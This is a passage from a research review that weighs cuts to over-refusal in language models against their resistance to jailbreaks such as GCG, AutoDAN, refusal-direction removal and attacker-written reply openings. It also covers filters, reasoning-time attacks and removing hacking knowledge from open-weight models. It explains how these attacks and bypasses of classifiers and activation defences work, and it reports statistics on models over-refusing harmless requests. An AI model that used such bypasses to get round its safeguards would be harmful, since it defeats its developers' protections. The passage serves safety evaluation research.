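| Success when the attacker writes the reply's opening | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 31.5 |
| AutoDAN success | 87.0 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 90.0 |

The rise to 99% overstates how much more the models answer. "Useful replies" is the useful safety rate, which counts safe partial answers as successes, and the training replies are models of exactly that kind of answer. The test prompts also come from the same process as the training prompts. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Qwen's rate rose less, from 53.3% to 77.5%. (The OR-Bench figures for Llama-3.2-1B are identical to those for another model in the paper, which is probably a copying error.)

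Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improves or maintains resistance. The GCG results support "maintains" but not "improves". On Qwen, the attack succeeded on 103 of 200 requests before the training and 91 after. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 4. On Llama, the counts were 93 and 92, and the interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 9, so this test could easily have missed a moderate loss of resistance. The paper gives no GCG result for the third model, Gemma-2-2B.

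Attack success is lower after FalseReject training in all 11 of the paper's comparisons across the three models, counting both versions of AutoDAN. Most of the differences are small, and the 11 results are far from independent because they come from only three pairs of models. Still, a pattern this consistent would be surprising if the training had seriously weakened the models' resistance.

The threshold model gives another reason to think that it did not. If FalseReject training had only raised Qwen's threshold for refusing, the increase in hard OR-Bench prompts answered, from 53.3% to 77.5%, would require a shift of 0.67 standard deviations. The same shift would have raised GCG's success rate from 51.5% to about 76%, but the measured rate was 45.5%. Such a shift would be easy to detect with an attack that succeeds about half the time, so the training probably improved the model's ability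 to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

The experiment cannot show whether a hardened model would keep its resistance, because GCG already broke both Tulu-only models on about half of the requests, so they had little resistance to lose. Zhang and colleagues don't state the attack's budget, which judge scored it, or whether they searched for new suffixes for each model. If they reused suffixes from the Tulu-only models, the retrained models would look more resistant than they are.

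The paper attributes the lower attack rates to training on replies with explicit reasoning, which it says teaches safety beyond the first few words. As evidence, it compares next-token probabilities in the trained and pretrained models across 1,000 refusals. After the first five tokens, the FalseReject versions differed more from the pretrained models than the official chat versions did. But these were refusals of FalseReject's own harmless prompts, and the training teaches models not to refuse such prompts. The larger difference may reflect that lesson and have little to do with resistance.

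Zhang and colleagues also made a version of the data with long written-out reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B trained only on general reasoning examples gave safe replies to 32% of AdvBench requests. With FalseReject examples added, it gave safe replies to all of them, and its rate of useful replies on the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 97.8% to 99.9%. Unsafe replies and over-refusals both fell, but the attack tests did not include these reasoning models.

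### Changing the weight on harmless examples

Coalson and Hong come closest to measuring a trade-off curve. Their fail-closed training builds several independent refusal mechanisms into a model, and a weight in the loss, λ, controls how strongly training preserves the original replies to harmless prompts. They trained Gemma-2-2B with λ at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. From the lowest λ to the highest, the response rate rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average success rate of four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a collection of handwritten prompts) rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Without fail-closed training, the same attacks averaged 54.8%.

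Attack success rose by 1.7 points while the response rate rose by 53.7, or about 0.03 points of attack success for each point of response rate. If λ had only moved a threshold, the same rise in response rate would have raised attack success to about 10%. The 10% estimate is rough, because a rate of 0.1% represents very few successful attacks.

Much of the gain in response rate came from undoing extreme over-refusal. The response rate here appears to be the average of the rates on XSTest and on everyday Alpaca prompts. If so, even if the model trained with λ = 0 refused every XSTest prompt, it must also have refused at least 18% of the everyday prompts, which is too many for any developer to release it. At λ = 1, the setting Coalson and Hong chose, their main results for this model average a 92.6% response rate and a 1.7% success rate across the four attacks. Raising λ from 1 to 2 therefore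 increased the response rate by only about two points, and the change in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment provides the least evidence about this upper end of the curve, which matters most to a developer whose model already answers most requests.

The attacks may also have been too weak to reveal how much resistance the model lost, since none of them targeted the fail-closed design. In the threshold model, 0.1% and 1.8% are about one standard deviation apart. An adaptive attack that shifted harmful requests by another two standard deviations would raise those rates to about 14% and 46%. The flat curve is good evidence about standard GCG, but it is weak evidence about a determined attacker because nobody has run such an attack on these models. Coalson and Hong also don't report how λ affects direction removal or attacks that write the reply's opening.

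LoRA training, which raised the hardened Gemma-2-9B's response rate, also raised Llama-3-8B's combined response rate on XSTest and Alpaca from 95.2% to 97.2%. Average attack success changed by at most about 0.6 points.

### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

To reduce over-refusal, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* replaces generic harmless examples with a much smaller set matched to the harmful training requests. The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models with refusals already removed, and also applied a form of recovery training to Llama 2. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with generic examples to the result with matched ones.

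| Training and model | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% | 0.0% → 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% → 51.6% | 0.5% → 4.9% | 0.3% → 3.6% |
| Recovery training, Llama 2 | 99.9% → 55.3% | 18.2% → 25.1% | 3.3% → 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama-3-8B | 98.5% → 57.1% | 8.2% → 25.3% | 0.3% → 9.7% |

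Refusals of harmless prompts fall by at least 40 points in every row, and harmful answers rise in every row. Most tests used plain harmful requests, and none used a gradient attack. For Llama 2, the tester also wrote an agreeing opening for the reply, and harmful answers rose slightly more than they did with plain requests on the fine-tuned Llama 3. The study identified refusals by stock phrases, on both harmful and harmless requests, so a change in a model's wording could distort either column.

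After fine-tuning on generic examples, Llama-3-8B could barely distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. It refused 99.9% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and 98.6% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests. Reducing this model's over-refusal would lose very little useful safety, since it was refusing nearly everything that looked alarming. Even the matched version refused far more harmless prompts than the model did before safety training, when it refused 16.8% of the hard OR-Bench set.

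The researchers also tried harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful training data. With the closest matches, Llama-3-8B refused 21.1% of ordinary user requests from the Koala set and gave harmful answers to 8.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. Dropping one element from each example raised refusals to 54.6% and lowered harmful answers to 3.5%, which the researchers present as an inherent tension between safety and over-refusal. The loosest rewrites did worse on both measures than dropping one element, with rates of 60.3% and 4.2%. The choice of examples can therefore make a model better or worse overall, as well as trade one measure against the other.

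In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with two safety-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They gave each model 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised with role-play, hypothetical settings and similar devices. Each model replied to each prompt 64 times, and three judge models voted on whether each reply was harmful. For training, the researchers kept about 2,400 prompts that had drawn both harmful and harmless replies, and used one of the model's own harmless replies as the target for each.

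The researchers then trained on either the hardest half of the pool or a random half. They repeated both runs with added harmless prompts, which were written in the same disguised style and paired with the model's own answers. Harmful and harmless examples alternated, so the model saw the same harmful prompts in the same order as before. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the harmless prompts unusually well, although the mixed versions had twice as many training examples.

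| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: disguise-style harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: disguise-style harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest half, harmless prompts added | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Random half, harmless prompts added | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

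Adding harmless prompts cut refusals by 24 to 49 percentage points and raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. Gupta and colleagues call this increase modest, and it is small in percentage points, but attack success at least doubled in every case, which matters to an attacker who can try many prompts. Refusals of plain harmless requests also fell, from 32.0% to 14.3% for the 8B model trained on the hardest half, but they stayed well above the original 4.5%.

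One of the paper's own results contradicts its further claim that the mixed models stay well below the original models' attack success rates on all three safety tests. On WildGuardMix, another collection of disguised requests, attacks succeeded against the original 8B model 3.2% of the time and against the random-half mixed version 4.4% of the time. The mixed version also refused 39.8% of the collection's harmless prompts written in a disguised style, compared with 20.2% for the original. On this test, the whole procedure appears to have slightly weakened the model's resistance to attacks and increased its over-refusal.

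A control experiment suggests that some of the lost safety comes from further training itself rather than from learning to answer borderline requests. The researchers trained the same models on ordinary harmless prompts only. After the longer version of this training, the 3B model's rate of harmful answers on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 8.0% to 16.6%, while refusals of disguise-style harmless prompts changed little. Further training of almost any kind can erode refusal. Studies that compare a model before and after training to reduce over-refusal therefore need a control like this. Without one, researchers may blame the higher response rate for damage that any extra training would have done.

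Like the trigger study, this one ran no gradient search. Its attack prompts were fixed in advance, and the training and test prompts came from the same collection. The results show how well the model learned to handle one style of disguise, but the study did not test how hard it would be to find a new input that works.

### Refusals that give only reasons

Developers can also change the refusals in the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock statement, such as an apology followed by "I can't help", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only which parts of the refusals they kept.

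Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the refusals contained both the stock statement and a reason, 48% when they contained only the statement, and 71% when they contained only the reason. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 49%, 56% and 75%. Reasons that named the requested action raised the rates to 80% for Llama and 83% for Mistral. Moving the stock statement from the beginning of the refusal to the end raised Llama's rate from 39% to 60%.

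Leaving out the statement and keeping only the reasons slightly weakened resistance to plain harmful requests. On AdvBench, Llama's rate of harmful answers stayed at 2%, while Mistral's rose from 1% to 4%. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests, Llama's rate rose from 2% to 6% and Mistral's from 0% to 6%. Across four collections that Kim and Kim describe as jailbreak-style (HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench), the average rate fell from 21% to 20% for Llama and from 16% to 15% for Mistral.

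The response rate appears to rise substantially with almost no loss of resistance, but only on an undemanding test. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply harmful requests to which a tester normally adds an attack, and the main experiments include no reported gradient search. The results therefore provide little evidence about white-box resistance.

A GCG test would be useful here because GCG is designed to make a model open its reply with agreement. Kim and Kim found that a model trained on stock statements was more certain of its first token, on both harmful and alarming-looking prompts, than one trained on reasons alone. A less certain opening might be easier for an attacker to change, but a model that does not rely on a fixed opening might recover better after the change. The tester would need a judge that reads the whole reply, because a rule that looks for stock refusals would count many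 of these models' refusals as harmful answers.

Stock statements seem to cause over-refusal because the model easily associates them with particular words. The researchers added a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", to the reasons in the safety examples. Llama then answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, although the opening has nothing to do with refusal. Replacing the stock statement with 15 different wordings raised the share answered from 39% to 55%, well below the 71% answered with reasons alone.

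In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's response rate on harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The rate stayed between 88% and 90% when they chose a different word. The result for "money" is less clear. The rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% for every other choice, so most of the drop cannot come from a specific link between the word and the statement.

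### Changes made while the model runs

Some methods reduce refusals without training. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) estimated which words in a prompt contributed most to a refusal, then tried three ways of reducing their influence. The first is to tell the model to ignore those words, and the second is to have a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them. The third, attention steering, makes the model attend less to the words and slightly suppresses their effect on its output. The researchers describe all three as needing no access to the model's parameters, but attention steering requires control over the model's internal computation, which users of closed models don't have.

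They tested four Llama chat models on harmless and harmful prompts from their own benchmark, XSB. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models answered.

| Model | Prompts | No change | Ignore words | Rephrase | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmless | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| | Harmful | 39.0 | 40.5 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Harmless | 86.8 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
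| | Harmful | 28.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless | 88.4 | 91.5 | 96.8 | 93.6 |
| | Harmful | 65.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 91.6 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| | Harmful | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

Every method made every model answer more harmless and more harmful prompts, but the size of the trade-off varied greatly. Averaged over the four models, attention steering raised the answer rate by 5.5 points on harmless prompts and 10.8 on harmful ones, while rephrasing raised it by 7.5 and 3.1 points. All four models answered more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones with rephrasing than with attention steering, so a developer choosing between the two would have no reason to accept the extra harmful answers.

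The damage from attention steering is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that an adversarial suffix drew attention away from the harmful instruction. Attention steering makes a similar change by design, for both harmless and harmful requests.

Yuan and colleagues did not attack any of these models. The high answer rates in the harmful rows suggest that the prompts are milder or the scoring looser than on most safety tests. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered more than two-thirds of the supposedly harmful prompts. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

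### How the designs compare

The table sets these experiments against the main requirements for a test of white-box resistance.

| What raised the response rate | Hardened model? | Gradient attack? | New search on each version? | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseReject examples | No | GCG | Not stated | No |
| Higher λ in fail-closed training | Yes | GCG | Yes | No |
| Trigger-matched examples | Only Llama 2, through recovery training | No | No search | No |
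| Harmless prompts added to self-mined hard ones | Yes, against written attack prompts | No | No search | No |
| Reasons without stock refusals | No | None in the main experiments | No search described | No |
| Run-time changes | No | No | No search | No |

The λ experiment is the only one that uses a gradient search against each version of a model hardened against white-box attacks, and it covers one model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate model at each setting, whereas a developer would more often retrain a finished model to refuse less. That retraining could weaken the finished model's defence, as the ClearHarm control shows for ordinary safety tuning. The largest gap in the evidence is in the last column, because adaptive attacks have broken defences that looked strong against standard ones.

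### Why better examples cost less than suppressing refusal

Percentage points make these methods hard to compare because the models started with very different refusal rates. Recovering an answer is easier when a model refuses almost everything than when it already answers 95% of harmless requests. The threshold model allows changes to be compared in standard deviations instead. A method that only moves the threshold should shift harmless and harmful requests by the same number of standard deviations, while one that improves separation should shift harmless requests further. The distances below are calculated from the reported rates with the inverse of Φ.

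| Method and model | Harmless requests answered | Distance | Harmful requests answered | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention steering, Llama-2-7B | 94.0% → 96.8% | 0.30 | 39.0% → 50.0% | 0.28 |
| Attention steering, Llama-3-8B | 88.4% → 93.6% | 0.33 | 65.0% → 78.5% | 0.40 |
| Rephrasing, Llama-3-8B | 88.4% → 96.8% | 0.66 | 65.0% → 68.0% | 0.08 |
| λ from 0 to 2, Gemma-2-2B | 40.8% → 94.5% | 1.83 | 0.1% → 1.8% | 0.99 |
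| Harmless prompts added to hardest half, Llama-3-8B | 16.2% → 51.0% | 1.01 | 2.1% → 5.1% | 0.40 |
| Matched instead of generic examples, Llama-3-8B | 0.15% → 40.8% | 2.73 | 1.4% → 8.0% | 0.80 |
| FalseReject examples, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3% → 77.5% | 0.67 | 51.5% → 45.5% | −0.15 |

On these two models, attention steering behaves almost exactly like a threshold shift. On the other two, it moved harmless requests further than harmful ones. All the training methods moved harmless requests at least 1.8 times as far as harmful ones. These distances are rough because the test sets differ and some rates depend on only a few replies, but the contrast between training and steering on these two models is large.

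The worst result from the trigger study was under reinforcement learning, where matched examples raised harmful answers on SORRY-Bench by 17 points, compared with 7 under fine-tuning. In standard deviations, the two rises are similar, at 0.73 and 0.80. The rise in points was larger under reinforcement learning mainly because that version started closer to the middle of the curve, where the same shift affects more requests.

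A likely explanation is that closely matched examples, like the harmless requests about office filing cabinets, teach the model which features of a request matter. FalseReject replies also spell out the safe and unsafe readings. Suppressing attention to alarming words gives the model no such information, and it weakens a signal the model also relies on to refuse harmful requests.

Evidence from activations partly supports this account. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on activations from three models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones. The classifiers worked well on those two groups but tended to label over-refused prompts from OR-Bench as harmful. They conclude that training against attacks inevitably increases over-refusal, because harmful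 and over-refused prompts push the weights in similar directions. One defence they tested cut attack success on Llama-3-8B to 5.5% but refused 76% of harmless prompts.

"Inevitably" is too strong. The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which differ in style and subject as well as harm, so the classifiers may have learned to detect alarming language. Further training can also reduce the overlap, as the results for X-Boundary suggest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues themselves propose weighting each harmful example by how much it overlaps with over-refused prompts, and adding training refusals that begin after a harmful opening. They report a better balance than earlier defences.

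A model that separates harmful from harmless requests better on ordinary tests will not necessarily resist attacks, because an attacker may be able to imitate whatever the model has learned to treat as innocent. FalseReject training teaches models to look for innocent readings, and the self-mined method teaches them to answer some disguised requests. Both help real users, but tests that use only plain harmful requests and old attack prompts cannot measure how much either would help an attacker.

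## Reasoning, outside filters and removed knowledge

Developers can also make safety depend less on trained refusals. They can have the model reason about a request before it replies, use separate software to check the request and the reply, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Any of these methods might let them relax the refusals so that the model answers more harmless requests. The methods differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who has the weights.

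### More time to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its reply, and a developer can let it write more or fewer of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the amount of this reasoning in two early models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and attacked them at each setting. They did not train the models further to resist the attacks.

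Many of their tests used arithmetic instead of harmful requests. The prompt contained a maths problem, a marked passage and an instruction to ignore that passage. The attacker controlled the passage and used it to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus 1. It is clear whether such an attack has worked, so the judge cannot distort the result. In most of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as thinking time increased.

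One of the attacks used the weights to fill the marked passage with free vectors, as an embedding attack does, and followed the gradient to raise the probability of a chain of reasoning that ended in the wrong answer. The researchers then tested the vectors on new problems. Longer thinking helped the model on nearly every task but did not stop the attack. With no limit on the size of the vectors, adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to 100%. With a limit, a large enough number of vectors still worked well at the longest thinking times tested. This is also only indirect evidence about refusal, since the model has no reason to refuse a maths problem.

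Results on harmful requests were mixed. Forty human red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at its shortest thinking time and 22.6 at its longest, but about 16 at each of the three settings in between. The researchers also tried each successful prompt at the other settings, where 36% worked at the shortest thinking time and 19% at the longest. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of long thinking, because the prompts reused at the shortest setting had all beaten a model that thought for longer, while those reused at the longest had only beaten models that thought less.

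Thinking time made little difference when the attacker was another language model that kept rewriting the harmful request. It succeeded within a few tries at every setting. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model. The rewriting often removed any sign of harmful intent and left a question with legitimate uses, which OpenAI's policies allowed the model to answer. The judge still scored the reply against the original request. If this explanation is right, training the model to refuse these questions would have added to over-refusal. More thinking helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle where the limit should be when the rule is unclear, and many harmless prompts that look alarming fall close to that limit.

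The study measured attack success but not over-refusal. FalseReject training made reasoning models safer and more willing to answer, but only in tests without an attack.

Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so become easier to attack, though it worked much less well on o1-preview. At every reasoning setting but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the most thinking than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. A company that hosts a model can watch for unusually short or long reasoning. Someone who holds the weights can cut the reasoning short or write it themselves, without needing a special prompt.

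### Deciding before the reasoning starts

If a model makes its decision to refuse before it begins to reason, replacing the reasoning should do less damage. Activation consistency training aims for this, and Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it on five open reasoning models. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version that the original model answers. The two prompts share only their last few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At those tokens, training minimises

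L = Σ ‖ h_new(disguised request) − h_old(plain request) ‖²

summed over all layers and shared tokens. Here h_new is the activation in the model being trained and h_old the activation in a frozen copy of the original. Suppose that the plain request gives (4, 1) at some layer and the disguised one gives (1, 3). The squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13, and training pulls the second point towards the first, from which the model normally goes on to refuse. A further term pairs ordinary harmless prompts with themselves, to keep the model's behaviour on them unchanged. The researchers used only about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model.

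They compared this with output training, in which the model learns to give a disguised request the same reasoning and reply that the original model gave to the plain request. They tested both methods by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each version. The attacker had up to 40 tries per request, and one harmful reply counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded, along with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

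| Model | No defence | Output training | Activation training | MMLU before and after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 60.9 → 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 69.6 → 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | 75.9 → 70.1 |

These results are strong against an adaptive attacker, but the method is not a general solution. When Shah and colleagues used it against prompt injection, adaptive attacks still succeeded at least 37% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded at least 32% of the time. Activation training also made the models somewhat less capable, lowering MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points. Output training did just as well on gpt-oss-20b and lowered MMLU scores by at most about 2.4 points.

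In the threshold model, activation training should reduce the shift that an attacker can cause without moving the threshold, so it need not increase wrong refusals. Whether it does is unclear, because the paper reports wrong refusals only for a related experiment, in which the researchers took the average change in activations from training and added it to the original Qwen3-8B. Wrong refusals stayed near zero at moderate strengths but reached about 21% at the highest strength, where the model refused almost all the disguised harmful requests.

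The harmless training prompts were everyday instructions, none of them in the disguised style of the attacks. Self-mined training on disguised harmful prompts alone made Llama models refuse most harmless prompts in the same style. Activation training may have a similar effect, and MMLU questions would hardly reveal it.

The defence only partly protects against an attacker who has the weights. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that argued for answering, all five activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models complied. They also wrote the first sentence of a harmful reply for Qwen3-8B, and the model still refused all 82 requests. This improves on the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, which usually complied when an attacker wrote the opening.

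But subtracting the average change from the activations made the trained Qwen3-8B comply with most disguised requests. The effect was also clear on Qwen3-1.7B and weaker or partial on the other three models. Calculating this change requires both the original and trained models, and a developer might publish only the trained one. An attacker could still look for an ordinary refusal direction, which requires only sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues ran no gradient search and acknowledge that one might get past the defence.

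### Filters around a hosted model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can put classifiers around it, so the model doesn't have to detect every attack itself. An input classifier checks the request and can block it before the model replies. An output classifier checks the reply and can cut it off, so it may catch a harmful request whose wording looked innocent.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of its first system of this kind, reports that 86% of advanced attacks succeeded against Claude alone in automated tests. With the classifiers added, 4.4% succeeded, so only about one in 20 of the attacks that beat the model also beat the classifiers. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and required 23% more computing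 power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that refuses 0.05% of real traffic. It evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the earlier system examined replies alone. To limit computation, a small classifier first checks the model's activations on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

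Having two stages also reduces false alarms. If the small classifier flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the larger one blocks 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of harmless exchanges. However, either stage can miss harmful exchanges. If the stages catch 98% and 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach them, together they catch about 93%. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges even on weak evidence, because the second checks only what the first flags.

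A false-alarm rate on real traffic mostly reflects how rarely ordinary users ask anything alarming. The classifiers in the 2025 test also covered only dangerous chemistry, while a model's own refusals have to cover every kind of harm. In Jordan's tests, the filter on Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. That filter may cover different topics, but the gap shows why a 0.05% rate would do little to reassure a security professional or a chemist.

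Filters made by others can be much weaker. Shah and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether incoming text contains a prompt injection. With Qwen3-8B as that model, PromptArmor detected only 21% to 32% of the attacks, depending on the test set.

A filter can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A user with a harmless request may then still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker gets no more help than the weaker model can give. Rerouting also makes the response rate harder to interpret. A tester who counts only refusals would score every rerouted request that gets an answer as a success, even though the user did not get the model they asked for.

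The company could also make the main model more cautious temporarily. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons on advice conversations and stories based on Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values. From each they subtracted a matching add-on trained on similar documents without the values. Applying the result to Qwen3.5-4B made multi-turn attacks fail about 30 percentage points more often. At the default strength, it also raised refusals on XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench by 10 to 18 points. An operator can change the strength while the model runs, so if only flagged conversations get the stronger setting, most users can avoid the extra refusals.

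The add-on without the values had the opposite effect when Lowet and Kurzeja used it alone. Refusals of harmless prompts fell sharply and attacks succeeded more often, even though the add-on's training documents contained no harmful requests. The ClearHarm control showed a similar loss of safety.

### What a filter can hide

A filter can let a company raise its model's response rate with little apparent loss of safety. In the invented table near the start, retraining doubled the cautious model's attack success rate. Suppose the original and retrained versions both run behind a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless exchanges, and that the filter's errors are independent of the model's.

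| Invented model | Harmless requests answered, with filter | Attack success, with filter | Attack success, weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69% | 1% | 20% |
| Retrained, resistance lost | 94% | 2% | 40% |

For the company, raising the response rate by 25 points looks worthwhile if attack success rises by only one point. But anyone who steals the weights gets a model that is much easier to attack. A test of the whole service could easily miss this change, so the company also has to test the model without its filter. Even the figures for the hosted service are optimistic, because a serious attacker would look for inputs that get past both the model and the filter.

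An attacker without a model's weights may try prompts optimised on an open model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guiding not Forcing* that prompts optimised on two open Llama models often worked on GPT-3.5 but succeeded on fewer than one in five requests to GPT-4. The GPT versions tested date from 2023 and early 2024. Shah and colleagues reported in May 2026 that attackers they had trained against particular open models did not carry over easily to newer frontier models. Both results suggest that a weakness in an open model is a poor guide to how often a ready-made attack will succeed on a well-defended closed one, but they do not show that the closed model would resist an attack optimised using its own weights.

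None of the filtering protects an open model from the person who runs it. The classifiers are separate programs, and that person can leave them out. The same is true of a classifier that reads activations, because the model can run without it. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps honest companies that build services on the model. But safeguards are harder to update once the weights have spread (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

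An attacker has little to bypass in some open models. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Leaving the knowledge out

No prompt or activation edit can draw out an ability that a model lacks. Removing dangerous material from the training data might therefore protect open-weight models where filters can't. It also shouldn't cause over-refusal, because a model doesn't need to refuse a request it can't carry out.

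Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used partway through training and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

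Moonshot then compared the release with a version trained without the cuts. The test gave each model the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint. Each model had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores of 90.5% without the cuts and 81% with them, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

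The four scores correspond to 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance, and DeepSeek beat the released model by one task. The rise from 7 tasks for Kimi K3 to 17 for its successor is too large to be chance. On these figures, the new training would have added 12 tasks without the data removal, which reduced that gain by only a sixth.

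The small effect is not surprising, because much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that can read a large program, find mistakes in it and keep testing its own fixes already has most of the skills an attacker needs. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so filtering the new data could not remove what the older model had already learned, which was a fair amount. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

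The attacks that defeat refusals cannot restore any ability the cuts removed, because GCG and the removal of a refusal direction only make a model use what it has already learned. But an attacker who disables every refusal in K3.1 Pro still has a model that can solve about 81% of the tasks.

A user with suitable data could try to use fine-tuning to teach the model what Moonshot left out. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights have been public since early November 2026 under a licence that permits fine-tuning. Moonshot's comparison does not measure how much work this would take, and an attacker may have little reason to try when DeepSeek's model scores about as well. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond what any model already offers.

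Removing knowledge can also harm honest users in a way that the response rate does not measure. The skill that lets a model exploit a flaw also helps a defender find the flaw and judge how serious it is. A model without that skill may give a defender a bad answer, which a tester who counts refusals will record as a success. The tester would have to check the quality of the answers to detect this harm, for instance by using the kind of requests that students made in the cyber defence competition.

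Other Chinese developers have made similar choices. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, so it can still put a filter in front of the model and change it later.
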